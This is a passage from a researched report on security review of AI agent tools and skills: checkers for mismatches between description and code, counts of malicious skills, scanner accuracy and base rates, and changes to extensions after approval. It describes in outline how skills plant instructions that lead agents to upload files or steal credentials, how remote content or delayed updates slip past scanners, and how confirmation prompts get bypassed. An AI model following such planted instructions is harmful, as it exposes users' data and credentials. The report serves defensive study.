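| State mutation | An undeclared effect changes something lasting | It opens the folder's permissions to every user of the machine |
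| Data leakage | An undeclared effect sends sensitive data out | It uploads the search term to a remote server |

The mismatches between description and code in real tools are more worrying than the invented ones. One tool submits orders to a cryptocurrency exchange. Its description states that the user must approve each order first, but the code contains no approval step. A model that relies on the description may therefore not ask the user itself, which would remove a safeguard that would otherwise have worked. Another tool converts "local" PDF files to text by uploading them to an outside service. A third should only echo a message but also adds a secret key from the machine's settings.

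### How the checker compares them

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker, which examines a tool in five steps without running it.

1. It searches the source code for the four usual ways to register a tool in Python and collects the tool's name, schema, description and entry function, where execution starts.
2. It follows calls from the entry function into other functions of the same project, up to three levels deep, and gathers their code into a bundle. It leaves out common library functions.
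3. It lists sensitive operations, such as web requests and the reading of secret keys, with their arguments where it can work them out.
4. It asks a language model, again Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and the bundle are consistent. In a separate prompt it asks whether they are inconsistent. Each answer consists of a label, either "consistent" or a subtype, and the reasons for it.
5. If the two labels match, the checker accepts them. If they differ, a further prompt weighs the reasons and decides.

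The paired questions matter because the model's answer depends heavily on the wording. The researchers tested the checker on 400 real tools that they had labelled by hand. When they asked only about consistency, the model found 47% of the inconsistent tools. When they asked only about inconsistency, it found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. The full procedure found 97%, with 4% of its alarms false, and needed the deciding prompt for 153 of the 400 tools. The model, code and descriptions were the same each time. If a language model reviews a tool by answering a single question, the phrasing is therefore likely to influence the verdict.

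Shi and colleagues also ran five other scanners on the 197 inconsistent tools in this sample. Each found between 5 and 90 of them, while DCIChecker found 192. The comparison favours DCIChecker, since the researchers had drawn half the sample from tools it had already flagged. A fairer test used 280 tools that a language model and a human expert had altered to make them inconsistent. DCIChecker detected 263 of them. MCPDiff, the closest rival, detected 112, although Shi and colleagues had to rebuild it from its published description. DCIChecker was weakest on ambiguous descriptions, where it caught 26 of 40, which is understandable because people can disagree about when a sentence is too vague.

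### How many tools are inconsistent

The main survey covered 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description. One likely cause is that MCP's Python kit takes the description from a comment in the code if the developer does not write one separately. If the comment is missing too, the tool has no description.

DCIChecker marked 1,907 (11.2%) of the 17,030 tools with valid descriptions as inconsistent. The paper's headline figure of 9.93% uses all 19,200 tools as its base. Inconsistent tools appeared on 775 servers (35%), but 60% of these tools were on 183 servers that had three or more each. On servers with several inconsistent tools, two-thirds of those tools share their server's most common subtype. This looks more like the result of particular developers' habits and templates than widespread deceit, though the data cannot show intent.

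Overclaiming is the most common fault, at 35.4% of cases. Undeclared side effects account for 24.8%, which works out to about 473 tools, or 2.8% of those with valid descriptions. The true share is probably higher, because Shi and colleagues count each tool only under its main subtype. The PDF converter, for example, both overclaims and leaks data.

The checker's errors also affect the total. Of the 400 tools in the sample, DCIChecker had flagged 200 and passed 200. Two researchers checked each verdict, and a third settled disagreements. They found 8 false positives among the flagged tools and 5 misses among the passed ones. The paper's 97% recall, the share of inconsistent tools that the checker finds, comes from this balanced sample. In the full survey, the checker passed almost eight tools for each one it flagged, so misses matter much more there. The correction below is calculated from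 the published figures and is not a result in the paper.

| | Flagged as inconsistent | Passed as consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in the survey | 1,907 | 15,123 |
| Errors among 200 checked by hand | 8 false positives | 5 misses |
| Estimated number truly inconsistent | 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831 | 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378 |

In total, roughly 2,209 tools are inconsistent, or 13% of those with valid descriptions. The checker would have found 1,831 of them, a recall of about 83%.

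This estimate is based on only five misses, each standing for about 76 tools in the survey, so changing a single verdict would move the total noticeably. The exact 95% confidence interval for 5 in 200 runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%, or about 120 to 870 missed tools. Recall could therefore be between 68% and 94%, and the share of inconsistent tools between 11% and 16%. These ranges do not include the smaller uncertainty about false positives or any mistakes by the human reviewers.

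If a registry used DCIChecker to reject every flagged tool, one in forty of the tools it accepted would still be inconsistent, on the central estimate, compared with about one in eight at present. It would also wrongly reject about 76 consistent tools out of 17,030, whose authors could presumably appeal.

The results apply to Python servers whose source code is public. Outsiders can't check a remote server like the invoicing firm's this way unless the firm cooperates.

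### What Rice's theorem does and does not rule out

Better models will probably reduce the checker's errors, but a theorem published by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 limits how far they can improve it. The theorem covers properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

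Rice's theorem strictly concerns the function that a program computes, but the same reasoning covers effects such as sending data out:

1. Suppose an analyser could decide, for every program, whether it ever sends data out.
2. Take any program P that sends nothing, and write a tool that runs P and uploads a file once P has finished.
3. This tool uploads the file if P eventually finishes, and otherwise never does.
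4. The analyser's verdict on the tool would therefore settle whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can settle this for every program.

So no analyser can accept every program in a general-purpose language, always reach a verdict and always be right. The proof assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have a finite number of states, but far too many for an analyser to check. The theorem does not rule out analysers that give up one of these requirements.

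A platform can choose to accept only some programs. A person can read a ten-line function that adds two numbers and see that it sends nothing. More usefully, the platform can require authors to write tools in a restricted language. Suppose the language's only outward operation creates an event in the user's own calendar, without guests. Then no program in the language can upload a file, and Rice's theorem, which concerns only properties that some programs have and others lack, does not apply. But authors cannot write tools that need any other outward operation. Typed languages for agents extend this approach to whole sequences of calls.

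An analyser may also err in one direction only, by reporting every effect a program might have, including some that never occur. Computer scientists call this a safe over-approximation. If the analyser guarantees that the reported set R′ includes all of R (R ⊆ R′), and every reported effect is authorised (R′ ⊆ A), then R ⊆ A and the tool is under control. Such an analyser would reject the tool in the proof even if P never finished, because the code contains an upload. Honest authors would sometimes have to rewrite harmless code, but no unauthorised upload would get past the analyser.

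DCIChecker gives no such guarantee. It can miss an upload in a function four levels below the entry point, or misread one that is clearly visible in the code. These errors come from the checker's design and the limits of its model, and Rice's theorem sets no minimum for them. The theorem also does not explain why vague English is difficult to handle, since that problem lies in the description rather than the code.

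Chen and colleagues argue that no static analysis can rule out unsafe behaviour in open-ended work. Their argument therefore holds for an agent with a shell, but not for every tool. How much a safe analysis can establish depends on the language and the task. Python programs can assemble the name of a function while running, or execute text they have just downloaded. If a tool does either, a safe analysis has to assume that the tool can do anything the account permits. A safe analysis of a shell always ends with that assumption, so it adds nothing to an accurate one-line description of the shell.

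## Skills, and what review before installation can detect

A skill is easier to examine than the shell it often uses, because it describes one job. Its main file is ordinary text, and its scripts are usually readable source code. Some registries now scan skills before users install them, and several research groups have tried to count the harmful ones. Their estimates range from about one skill in 600 to more than one in four, mainly because they counted different things in different places.

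### How a skill is found, loaded and followed

To install a skill, a user finds it in a registry and copies its folder to where her agent looks for skills. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), she doesn't have to approve anything else. The model at first sees only the skill's name and description, which come from the header of its main file, `SKILL.md`. When she makes a request, the model compares it with the descriptions, picks a skill and follows the rest of that skill's file. An agent with many skills first runs a search to shorten the list.

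As with tools, an agent's choice of skill depends on what the skill's author wrote. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, note that agents select skills almost exclusively by their descriptive metadata, without observing how they behave. Once the model has opened a skill, the skill's text carries more authority than a web page or an email would. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, report that clients typically insert the text as if the user had sent it, along with an instruction to follow it carefully. The model then has no dependable way to tell the skill author's instructions from the user's.

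*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a harmful skill that contains no program. It summarises a table as promised, but its last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. Installing the skill doesn't change the agent's tool list. Strictly speaking, it doesn't change the effect surface either, since an agent that can read files and open network connections could already have uploaded this one. But the agent had no reason to do so without the skill's instruction. Pandey and colleagues describe what installation grants as "the standing to direct the agent, not new privilege".

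The header can also enlarge the effect surface. Pandey and colleagues point out that the specification defines its optional `allowed-tools` field as a list of tools approved in advance, although the name suggests a restriction. In at least one major agent, the field removes the confirmation prompts for those tools, so calls that the user would have refused can go through. Every other tool remains available.

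Few skill authors fill in the field for declaring tools, and those who do often leave something out. Pandey and colleagues had a language model read 6,309 skills from two registries and infer what each could do. Half showed evidence of running shell commands, 31% of sending data over the network and 13% of using credentials. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, 770 (12.7%) declared any tools, and 59% of those declared less than the package could do. Developers of phone apps and browser extensions, by contrast, used to ask for more permissions than they needed. A skill works even if it declares too little, whereas those systems enforced permissions, so an app that asked for too few would not work.

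### Why formal skills are easier to check

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a systematic survey from February, divides a skill into four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy that chooses the actions, a condition for when to stop, and an interface the agent uses to call it. The policy may be natural language, program code, a learned controller or a mixture. The survey finds that more formal representations allow stronger checks than natural language does.

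In the older planning languages of AI research, which Jiang and colleagues use as a comparison, every action comes with explicit preconditions and effects. A program can therefore check a plan step by step and establish whether a forbidden effect ever follows. Python code is harder to check, but its instructions have a fixed meaning. A sentence such as "tidy up the folder when you have finished" does not have a fixed meaning, so one model might delete two temporary files and another might delete the user's drafts. The result also depends on what is in the folder and what the user said earlier, so a reviewer who has only the skill cannot predict it.

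Formal planning languages, however, require somebody to have already described the world in symbols, while a skill in plain English can deal with whatever the agent comes across. Plain-English skills can express procedures that the typed plug-ins of 2023 could not, but reviewers now have to check plain English, which allows only the weakest checks.

### Three counts of harmful skills

The first large count covers December 2025, about two months after Anthropic introduced the format. For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community catalogues that index public code repositories. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose repository no longer existed, which left 31,132. Their scanner searched these for 14 patterns and found at least one in 26.1%.

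Liu, Wang and colleagues call each of these patterns a vulnerability, whether it reflects deliberate theft, careless code or a practice that could cause harm later, and their scanner cannot distinguish between the three. For example, they count a skill as vulnerable if it installs a software package without fixing its version. They also found patterns in 67.4% of skills for security testing, often because the testing requires them. The researchers think high-severity patterns, which appeared in 5.2% of all skills, strongly suggest malicious intent, but they set each pattern's severity in advance and did not investigate the intent behind each skill. On 200 skills labelled by hand, the scanner found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones, and 86.7% of its alarms were correct.

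Several of the same researchers then looked for skills designed to harm users. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a January 2026 snapshot of the same two catalogues, which by then held 98,380 skills, and narrowed it down in three steps.

1. Pattern rules, helped by a language model for the instructions, picked out 4,287 suspicious skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these several times in an isolated container with fake keys, and recorded its network connections, file access and system calls. Of the 4,287, 762 did something that called for a closer look.
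3. Two researchers read the logs and code of all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, which is 0.16% of the snapshot.

The third count concerns ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills there in early 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%, as The Hacker News reported. Of these, 335 belonged to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as wallet trackers, video summarisers and similar utilities. Their documentation looked professional and included a prerequisites section that told the user to install another program first. On a Mac, this program was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month. The harmful program was not in the skill's folder, and where the documentation asked the user to paste a command into her own terminal, restricting the agent's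 tools and permissions would not have stopped the installation.

At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. The campaign continued after the audit. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that by 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi had identified 824 malicious ones, including fake security scanners.

### Why the counts differ

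The 26.1% and 0.16% figures differ mostly because they use different definitions, since both describe the same catalogues a month apart. The 26.1% figure includes anything that could go wrong, while the 0.16% figure counts only cases where harmful behaviour appeared in a sandbox and two reviewers agreed.

Even the narrower definition leaves room for dispute. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills and classified only 95 as malicious. They judged 34 benign and the other 28 merely risky or of uncertain intent. Liu, Chen and colleagues had treated the registries' removal of all 157 after their report as confirmation, but a registry may well remove a skill on a credible complaint without investigating it. Liu, Chen and colleagues may also have missed malicious skills in the snapshot, because they never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern in the first step.

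The choice of registry matters because attackers concentrate on particular ones. Without ClawHavoc, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the rate in the January snapshot. In that snapshot too, one attacker was responsible for 54% of the confirmed cases. A registry's overall rate therefore depends largely on whether a campaign is under way there and how many copies its organiser has uploaded. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from public sources and traced 81% of them to two accounts. Yang and colleagues removed the duplicates from this set, which left 193 skills.

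Removals can make the figures too low or too high. A crawl finds only skills that are still listed, and Liu, Wang and colleagues lost 17% of theirs because the repositories had disappeared, some possibly because someone had noticed an attack. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that the security group Antiy CERT instead searched ClawHub's historical repository and counted 1,184 malicious packages. That total can include skills that users could no longer install.

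Reports also quote percentages without a clear denominator. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious, but that figure covers only the skills Bitdefender chose. *SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repeats Cisco's estimate that more than 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub. By Koi's count of the registry, 824 skills were less than 8% of the total.

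More recently, in July and August 2026, Pandey and colleagues scanned their 6,309 skills, which excluded the most popular skills and the unused ones. Their system classified 5.4% as malicious or suspicious, but about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly published tools for attacking computer systems, which security professionals also use. When the researchers rescanned 89 skills, 84% received the same classification.

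### Four ways to examine a skill

Reviewers can search a skill for known patterns, ask a language model about it, try to prove properties of its behavior, or run it and watch what it does.

| Method | What it examines | What it returns | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | The text and code in the folder | A list of findings, with a block above some level of severity | Harm done with ordinary commands or plain sentences |
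| Language-model review | The same files, read in the light of the skill's stated purpose | A reasoned judgement and a risk level | Threats that the model notices but considers harmless |
| Formal analysis | A model of the skill's operations, and its declared capabilities | A proof that the skill stays within its declaration, or no proof | Harm that the declaration allows, and anything outside the model |
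| Sandboxed execution | What an agent does when it uses the skill in isolation | A record of behaviour, with an alarm for suspicious chains of events | Whatever the agent happens not to do during the test |

Many products combine the first two. Yang and colleagues list three scanners on ClawHub: the registry's own pattern rules, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which can add a language model to its rules, and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language-model agent to inspect the files in stages.

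### Pattern rules

*SkillsMetric* is a rule-based scanner whose developers set out to find its limits. It counts dangerous keywords, looks for statistically unusual data and odd combinations of software libraries, traces sensitive information from where the skill reads it to where it leaves the machine, and compares the skill's description with its code. It adds the results into a score from 0 to 100 and flags skills that score 25 or more.

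Chen, Ji and colleagues tested the scanner on 2,000 ordinary skills and 266 malicious ones, most of which they had made by inserting an attack into a real skill. When one skill is picked at random from each group, the malicious one scores higher about 93% of the time. At the threshold, however, the scanner caught only 62% of the malicious skills. It caught 93% of those that send data out, 5 of the 12 that manipulate the agent in plain language, and none of the 11 that destroy the user's files. A malicious skill can delete a project folder with the same command that a harmless clean-up script uses, so a rule strict enough to catch the skill would also flag the script. The last two groups are small, so their detection rates are rough, but the same problem would affect any scanner of this type.

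The researchers also scanned the main files of 138,133 real skills, but not their scripts, and flagged 1.75%. The skills with the highest scores were mostly legitimate security tools.

*MalSkillBench* compares a wider range of products. Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. They generated 3,214 of the malicious skills, keeping only those that behaved harmfully when an agent ran them in a sandbox. Of the 12 detection tools they tested, the best one made specifically for skills reached an F1 score of 88.6%. F1 combines the share of malicious skills found with the share of flagged skills that are actually malicious, and is high only if both are. The strongest detector found 98.4% of the attacks in code but did far worse on attacks in the instructions. Tools made for ordinary software packages or for injected prompts worked poorly on skills, and one flagged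 3,979 of the 4,000 benign skills.

VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top when Guo and colleagues counted only real malicious skills found in public. Its detection rate rose by 66 percentage points. Most of those skills deliver familiar malware in one familiar way, so a registry that tunes its scanner on last winter's campaign could get excellent results and still be badly prepared for another kind of attack.

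### Language-model review

A language model can check whether an action fits the skill's purpose. SkillLite, a system by Ou and colleagues, does this with models small enough to run on local machines. It first uses fixed rules to collect sensitive operations. A small model then reads `SKILL.md` and infers what such a skill should need, and a second step judges the operations against that. Network access, for example, makes more sense for a skill that deploys software than for one that formats documents. SkillLite reached an F1 score of 0.905 on MalSkillBench, taking about 27 seconds per skill. It reached 0.807 on the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had found in real registries. Part of the drop may come from wrong labels, if Yang and colleagues are right that only 95 of those 157 skills are malicious.

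The approach relies on the purpose stated by the skill's author. An upload looks suspicious in a skill described as formatting documents but normal in one described as backing them up, and the author chooses the description.

Yang and colleagues ran six detectors on 1,477 skills from seven datasets. The best overall was skill-vetter, a skill that guides a coding agent through a review. It missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the benign ones, but no registry in the study uses it. The best detector that registries use, Cisco's skill-scanner, missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of the benign ones. Results also depended on the underlying model. On one set of real skills, AI-Infra-Guard had an F1 score of 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4. A registry that changes its model should therefore repeat its tests.

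For many of the missed skills, the detector found the harmful instruction but rated it too low to block the skill, or a later stage dismissed it as harmless or out of scope. These are errors of judgement, and better prompts can correct some of them. Rewriting skill-vetter's prompts raised its average F1 score in eight of nine settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points.

Rules and models miss different kinds of malicious skill. Chen, Ji and colleagues ran some of their malicious skills with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent and noted when it recognised the threat. The model recognised 84% of the skills that launch a hidden binary program, while the rules caught 42%. It recognised 56% of those that hide payloads inside other data, while the rules caught 93%. The comparison is preliminary, with fewer than 30 skills of each type.

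### False alarms in working registries

Scanners that do fairly well on benchmarks can be hard to use in practice. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills and found that it advised against installing 45.8% of them. Even if 12% of the registry were malicious and SkillSpector flagged all of those skills, about three quarters of its warnings would be for skills that are not malicious. Some of these warnings may still be reasonable. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) explains that a SkillSpector finding often reflects how much damage a skill could do, rather than actual abuse. A user who reads "do not install" is unlikely to make that distinction.

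Scanners' most common mistake is to treat a sensitive operation as an attack regardless of its purpose. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of skills for researchers and reports the library's scan results. Three of the scanner's rules regularly flag skills that read their own access key and contact their own service, which is how most online services work. Another rule once flagged almost every data-reading skill in the library as a possible step in data theft. Yang and colleagues also found cruder errors, such as a rule that treats the word "ignore" as an attempt to override the user's instructions.

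Scanners also give conflicting verdicts. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners on the 61,990 ClawHub skills that all three had examined, and their verdicts differed on 23,702 (38%). To find out which verdicts were right, two people with software security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The scanners had flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers considered worth flagging. The reviewers flagged any definite concern that called for human attention, so these figures are not comparable with detection rates for malicious skills. The sample was also drawn from 276 skills that had not changed between March and June, so it may not represent the registry.

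One remedy is to judge a skill together with the repository it comes from, since a command that looks alarming by itself may be an ordinary part of a well-known project. *Context Matters* (2026), which compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the registry skills.sh, argues for this approach.

### Formal analysis

Bhardwaj's SkillFortify tries to prove that a skill stays within its declared capabilities. It defines four levels of access for each kind of resource: none, read, write and administer. The analysis estimates the highest level the skill's operations could require and compares it with the declaration. If a skill declares read access to files but one of its operations could write to them, SkillFortify cannot prove that the skill is safe. Because the analysis over-approximates the access a skill needs, a theorem guarantees that a skill reported as safe cannot exceed its declaration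 when run, as long as it behaves as the model assumes.

In the notation for effects, this would show R ⊆ D for the part of the skill that the model covers. It would not show R ⊆ A, because a skill may openly declare access that the user would never have agreed to. Most skills also have no declaration to check against. Pandey and colleagues found that 87% of the skills they examined declared no tools, so an analysis that treated a missing declaration as "no access" would reject a large part of every registry. The guarantee is also of little use for instructions written in prose, which the agent interprets at run time.

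Bhardwaj also reports a practical test on 270 malicious and 270 benign skills, in which SkillFortify raised no false alarms and missed 7.4% of the malicious skills. These results are limited evidence for formal analysis, because the component that traces the flow of information found no skill that simple pattern matching had missed. The false-alarm rate may also be higher in an open registry, because the benign skills came from curated sources, which probably contain fewer doubtful cases. Even for skills like those tested, no false alarms in 270 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%.

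### Running the skill in a sandbox

Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology built SkillDetonate, which has an agent use a skill in a sandbox and monitors the resulting activity at the operating-system level. It marks sensitive data whenever something reads it and tracks the mark through files, programs, network connections and the agent's own text. A skill that steals data has to read it and send it somewhere, however the code is written. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*, SkillDetonate detected 97% of the attacks in a synthetic benchmark, with false positives near 2%, and 87% of real malicious skills. The researchers also found that disguising a skill gets it past most static scanners but hardly changes SkillDetonate's detection rate.

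Testing a skill by having an agent run it takes about two and a half minutes, several times as long as a static scan. The main weakness of this method is that it can observe only what the agent does. If the agent skips the harmful instruction during the test, the test misses it, which Help Net Security gives as the main reason real malicious skills escape detection.

Two other studies suggest how often that may happen. When Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills for their benchmark, 94.5% of the attacks in code worked in the sandbox, but only 75.8% of those in the instructions did. Where attacks in the instructions failed, the agent may have ignored an instruction that another agent might follow. Pandey and colleagues ran nearly all of their 6,309 skills once. Half had appeared capable of using a shell, but they observed only about one in twelve using one. They also found a family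 of skills with a setup script that changes the agent's persistent configuration. The agent in the sandbox never ran the script because none of the skills' files mention it.

### What an alarm means

A reviewer who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the skill is malicious. This depends on the scanner and also on how common malicious skills are in the registry. Let p be the share of skills that are malicious, d the share of malicious skills that set off an alarm, and f the share of harmless skills that do. The share of alarms that are true is then

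dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

SkillDetonate's detection rate on real skills gives d = 0.87, and its false-positive rate gives f = 0.02. The table shows the results for 10,000 skills, first with the share of malicious skills in the January snapshot and then with roughly the share that Koi found on ClawHub.

| | 0.16% malicious | 12% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 16 | 1,200 |
| True alarms | 14 | 1,044 |
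| False alarms | 200 | 176 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 6.5% | 85.6% |
| Malicious skills that pass | 2 | 156 |

The same scanner's alarms are correct about one time in fifteen in the first registry and about six times in seven in the second. It raises nearly the same number of false alarms in both, because nearly all skills in each registry are harmless.

Benchmarks hide this effect because so many of their skills are malicious. Half the skills in MalSkillBench are malicious, as are 12% of those in SkillsMetric's test. In one run of that test, 63% of SkillsMetric's alarms were correct. If 0.16% of the skills were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

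The result is sensitive to f, the less certain of the two rates. The 2% figure comes from the synthetic benchmark, not from a registry full of unusual but legitimate skills. If f were 4%, only about 3% of the alarms in the first registry would be true.

A registry does not know p, which is hard to estimate accurately from alarms when it is small. If a is the share of skills that set off an alarm, then p = (a − f)/(d − f). In the first registry, 214 alarms correspond to 16 malicious skills. If f were 2.1% instead of 2.0%, the same 214 alarms would correspond to about 4.

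### What reviewers can do with the alarms

In a registry where malicious skills are rare, automatic rejection would turn away about 14 harmless skills for every malicious one. Holding flagged skills until somebody has read them makes more sense, and is practical with a scanner as accurate as SkillDetonate. According to Xiong and Zhang, ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 skills in 91 days, or about 350 a day. Scanning 350 skills at two and a half minutes each takes about 15 hours on one machine, and a 2% false-positive rate would produce seven false alarms a day. Reading every skill that SkillSpector recommends against would mean reviewing about 160 a day. Updates to existing skills would add to both numbers, since a verdict covers only the version scanned.

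During a campaign, most alarms are true, so immediate quarantine is easier to justify. But a clean result is less reassuring, because 156 of the 8,780 skills that passed would be malicious, or one in 56. The formula also treats skills as independent, but campaigns publish hundreds of near-copies, so a scanner that misses one will probably miss most of the others. Once a reviewer confirms that one copy is malicious, they can search for the rest. The Hacker News quotes a researcher who found that all the ClawHavoc skills he had examined shared the same control server.

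Chen, Ji and colleagues suggest using fast rules to select the skills that a language model reads, with a sandbox as the last layer. They estimate that this would make review about 50 times cheaper than having the model read everything. But the model never reads a skill that the rules pass. If rules that catch 62% select the skills for a test that catches 87%, and the two make errors independently, together they catch 54%. Reviewers avoid this loss if they use the rules only to decide which skills to examine first.

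Since the ClawHavoc campaign, ClawHub has also let users report skills, and it hides a skill after more than three reports. It is doubtful that many people look closely enough to report anything, since 78% of the listings that Xiong and Zhang examined had neither a star nor a comment.

A skill can also pass all these checks and let the agent do far more than its user expects. Pandey and colleagues rated 1,621 skills as highly or critically exposed, meaning that they use powerful access, and found no sign of malice in 1,306 of them. A registry would help users more by listing what each of these skills can access than by labelling it "safe".

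## How an approved extension changes

When a reviewer approves a skill in March, the approval covers the files as they were then. By June its author may have released three more versions or sold the project, and an agent that loads the skill then will run the current files. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a system checks one thing and later uses another. In the notation for effects, the reviewer judged eff(n, x, c₀, w₀), but the agent's call causes eff(n, x, c₁, w₁). The approval still holds only if neither the code c nor the state of the services w has changed in a way that matters.

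The problem is older than agents, and it can arise even when a person checks the code. Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2025) describes a case at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript. A maintainer had to approve outsiders' code before an automated system tested it. The system compared dates to confirm that the code was older than the approval, but the code's author could set those dates, which let a researcher add code after the maintainer approved it. Node.js now compares hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the code.

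### Five routes of change

An approved extension, or the set of tools around it, can change in five ways.

| Route | What changes after approval | Who changes it | Whether the installed files change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's update | The extension's own files | The publisher | Yes |
| Change of ownership | The person behind the listing, and later the files | A buyer, a successor or a thief | Yes, at the next update |
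| Remote content | A page or file that the extension fetches while it runs | Whoever controls the address | No |
| Changed service | The server's code, or a service that it relies on | The server's operator or its suppliers | No |
| Self-written tool | The agent's own set of tools and skills | The model | New files appear that nobody has reviewed |

### Updates and changes of ownership

Most updates fix faults, and users generally want them soon. The coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex update plug-ins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. A publisher can therefore pass review with a harmless version and later send the same users a harmful one without them clicking anything.

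Attackers used delayed changes of this kind on the skills.sh registry, in a campaign that came to light in August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports the findings of the security company Zenity Labs. The attackers copied existing skills under similar names and left the copies harmless until they had many installs. They then added instructions for agents to collect access keys and other credentials and send them out.

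One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, according to Zenity Labs, the only source for that figure. It counts installations rather than people, so a developer who sets up ten machines may add ten to the total. It doesn't show how many installed copies received the harmful version, and Zenity Labs could not say how many people the attackers had robbed.

Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity Labs had identified, but anyone who installed one still has to delete it. Zenity Labs also found hundreds of empty packages whose names the attackers were apparently reserving for later use. Scanners can't flag these packages by their contents because there is nothing in them yet.

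A change of ownership is harder to notice than an ordinary update, because the listing keeps its name and its install count. The old maintainer may have handed the project over willingly or lost control of the account. Air Security, a company that studies attacks on agents, says it found 925 skills in active use that somebody had taken over from their original maintainers. It says these skills reach 134,000 agents. Air Security is the only source for both figures, and it has a commercial interest in the problem because it offers companies its own marketplace and filter.

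In October 2026, users of the code editor Cursor received an update to the Claude Code extension that carried Anthropic's name but that Anthropic had not made. Cursor confirmed that its marketplace had carried the tampered version, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026). It was available on 29 October from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected up to 5,000 users. The extension collected information about the machine and its user and tried to give the attacker lasting remote access. Cursor said that a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights.

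Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the security firm Phorion found the tampered package on Open VSX, a public marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation. Cursor's notice refers to Cursor's own marketplace. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Microsoft said Anthropic had confirmed that nobody had breached Anthropic's systems.

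Cursor removed the extension, closed the whole marketplace, replaced its access keys and rebuilt the marketplace before reopening it. That stopped new installations but did not repair machines that already had the extension. The extension had placed components outside its own folder, and Mynavi News warns that these could keep running after a user uninstalled it. Cursor advised affected users to take the machine off the network, run a repair script and replace every credential stored there. It told them to rebuild the system if they still could not be sure it was clean.

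### Changes outside the installed files

An extension's behaviour can also change after review even if its files do not. Air Security demonstrated this in June 2026 with a test skill that contained no harmful code but sent agents to an external web page, which the company could rewrite at any time. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner the company tried, including those of Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe. Air Security then changed the page's content. The skill was designed to do no damage, and it collected only users' email addresses.

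Air Security advertised the skill on Instagram and says it reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. No other source confirms the number, but the demonstration doesn't depend on it, because a scanner that reads stored files cannot check what a web page will contain next week. A stricter scanner could flag every skill that takes instructions from the web, but many legitimate skills consult online documentation, so this would add to the false alarms, which are already too common.

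Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network, a security research group, got a similar result with a code repository. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) explains that the repository contained no malicious line. Its setup steps led a coding agent to fetch commands from outside and run them, so neither a reviewer nor the agent could find them in the stored files. The group recommends that agents work out and show what a command will execute, instead of judging only its text. This moves the check much closer to the moment the command runs. The remote content could still change in the seconds between the check and the run, so the client would also have to run the same copy it had examined.

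Even that remedy is unavailable when a service changes. Remote content passes through the client, which can record it, but the invoicing firm could change its server without altering anything on the consultant's laptop. If the firm changes nothing, its card processor might still start storing card details by default, which alters w but not c.

### Pins, hashes, signatures and re-approval

Suppose a company has reviewed version 1.4 of a skill for filing expenses and wants its employees' agents to use only that version. It can combine four measures.

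1. Version pin: the company tells its clients to install version 1.4 and nothing newer. This stops automatic updates, but the clients still rely on the registry to go on serving the same files under that number.
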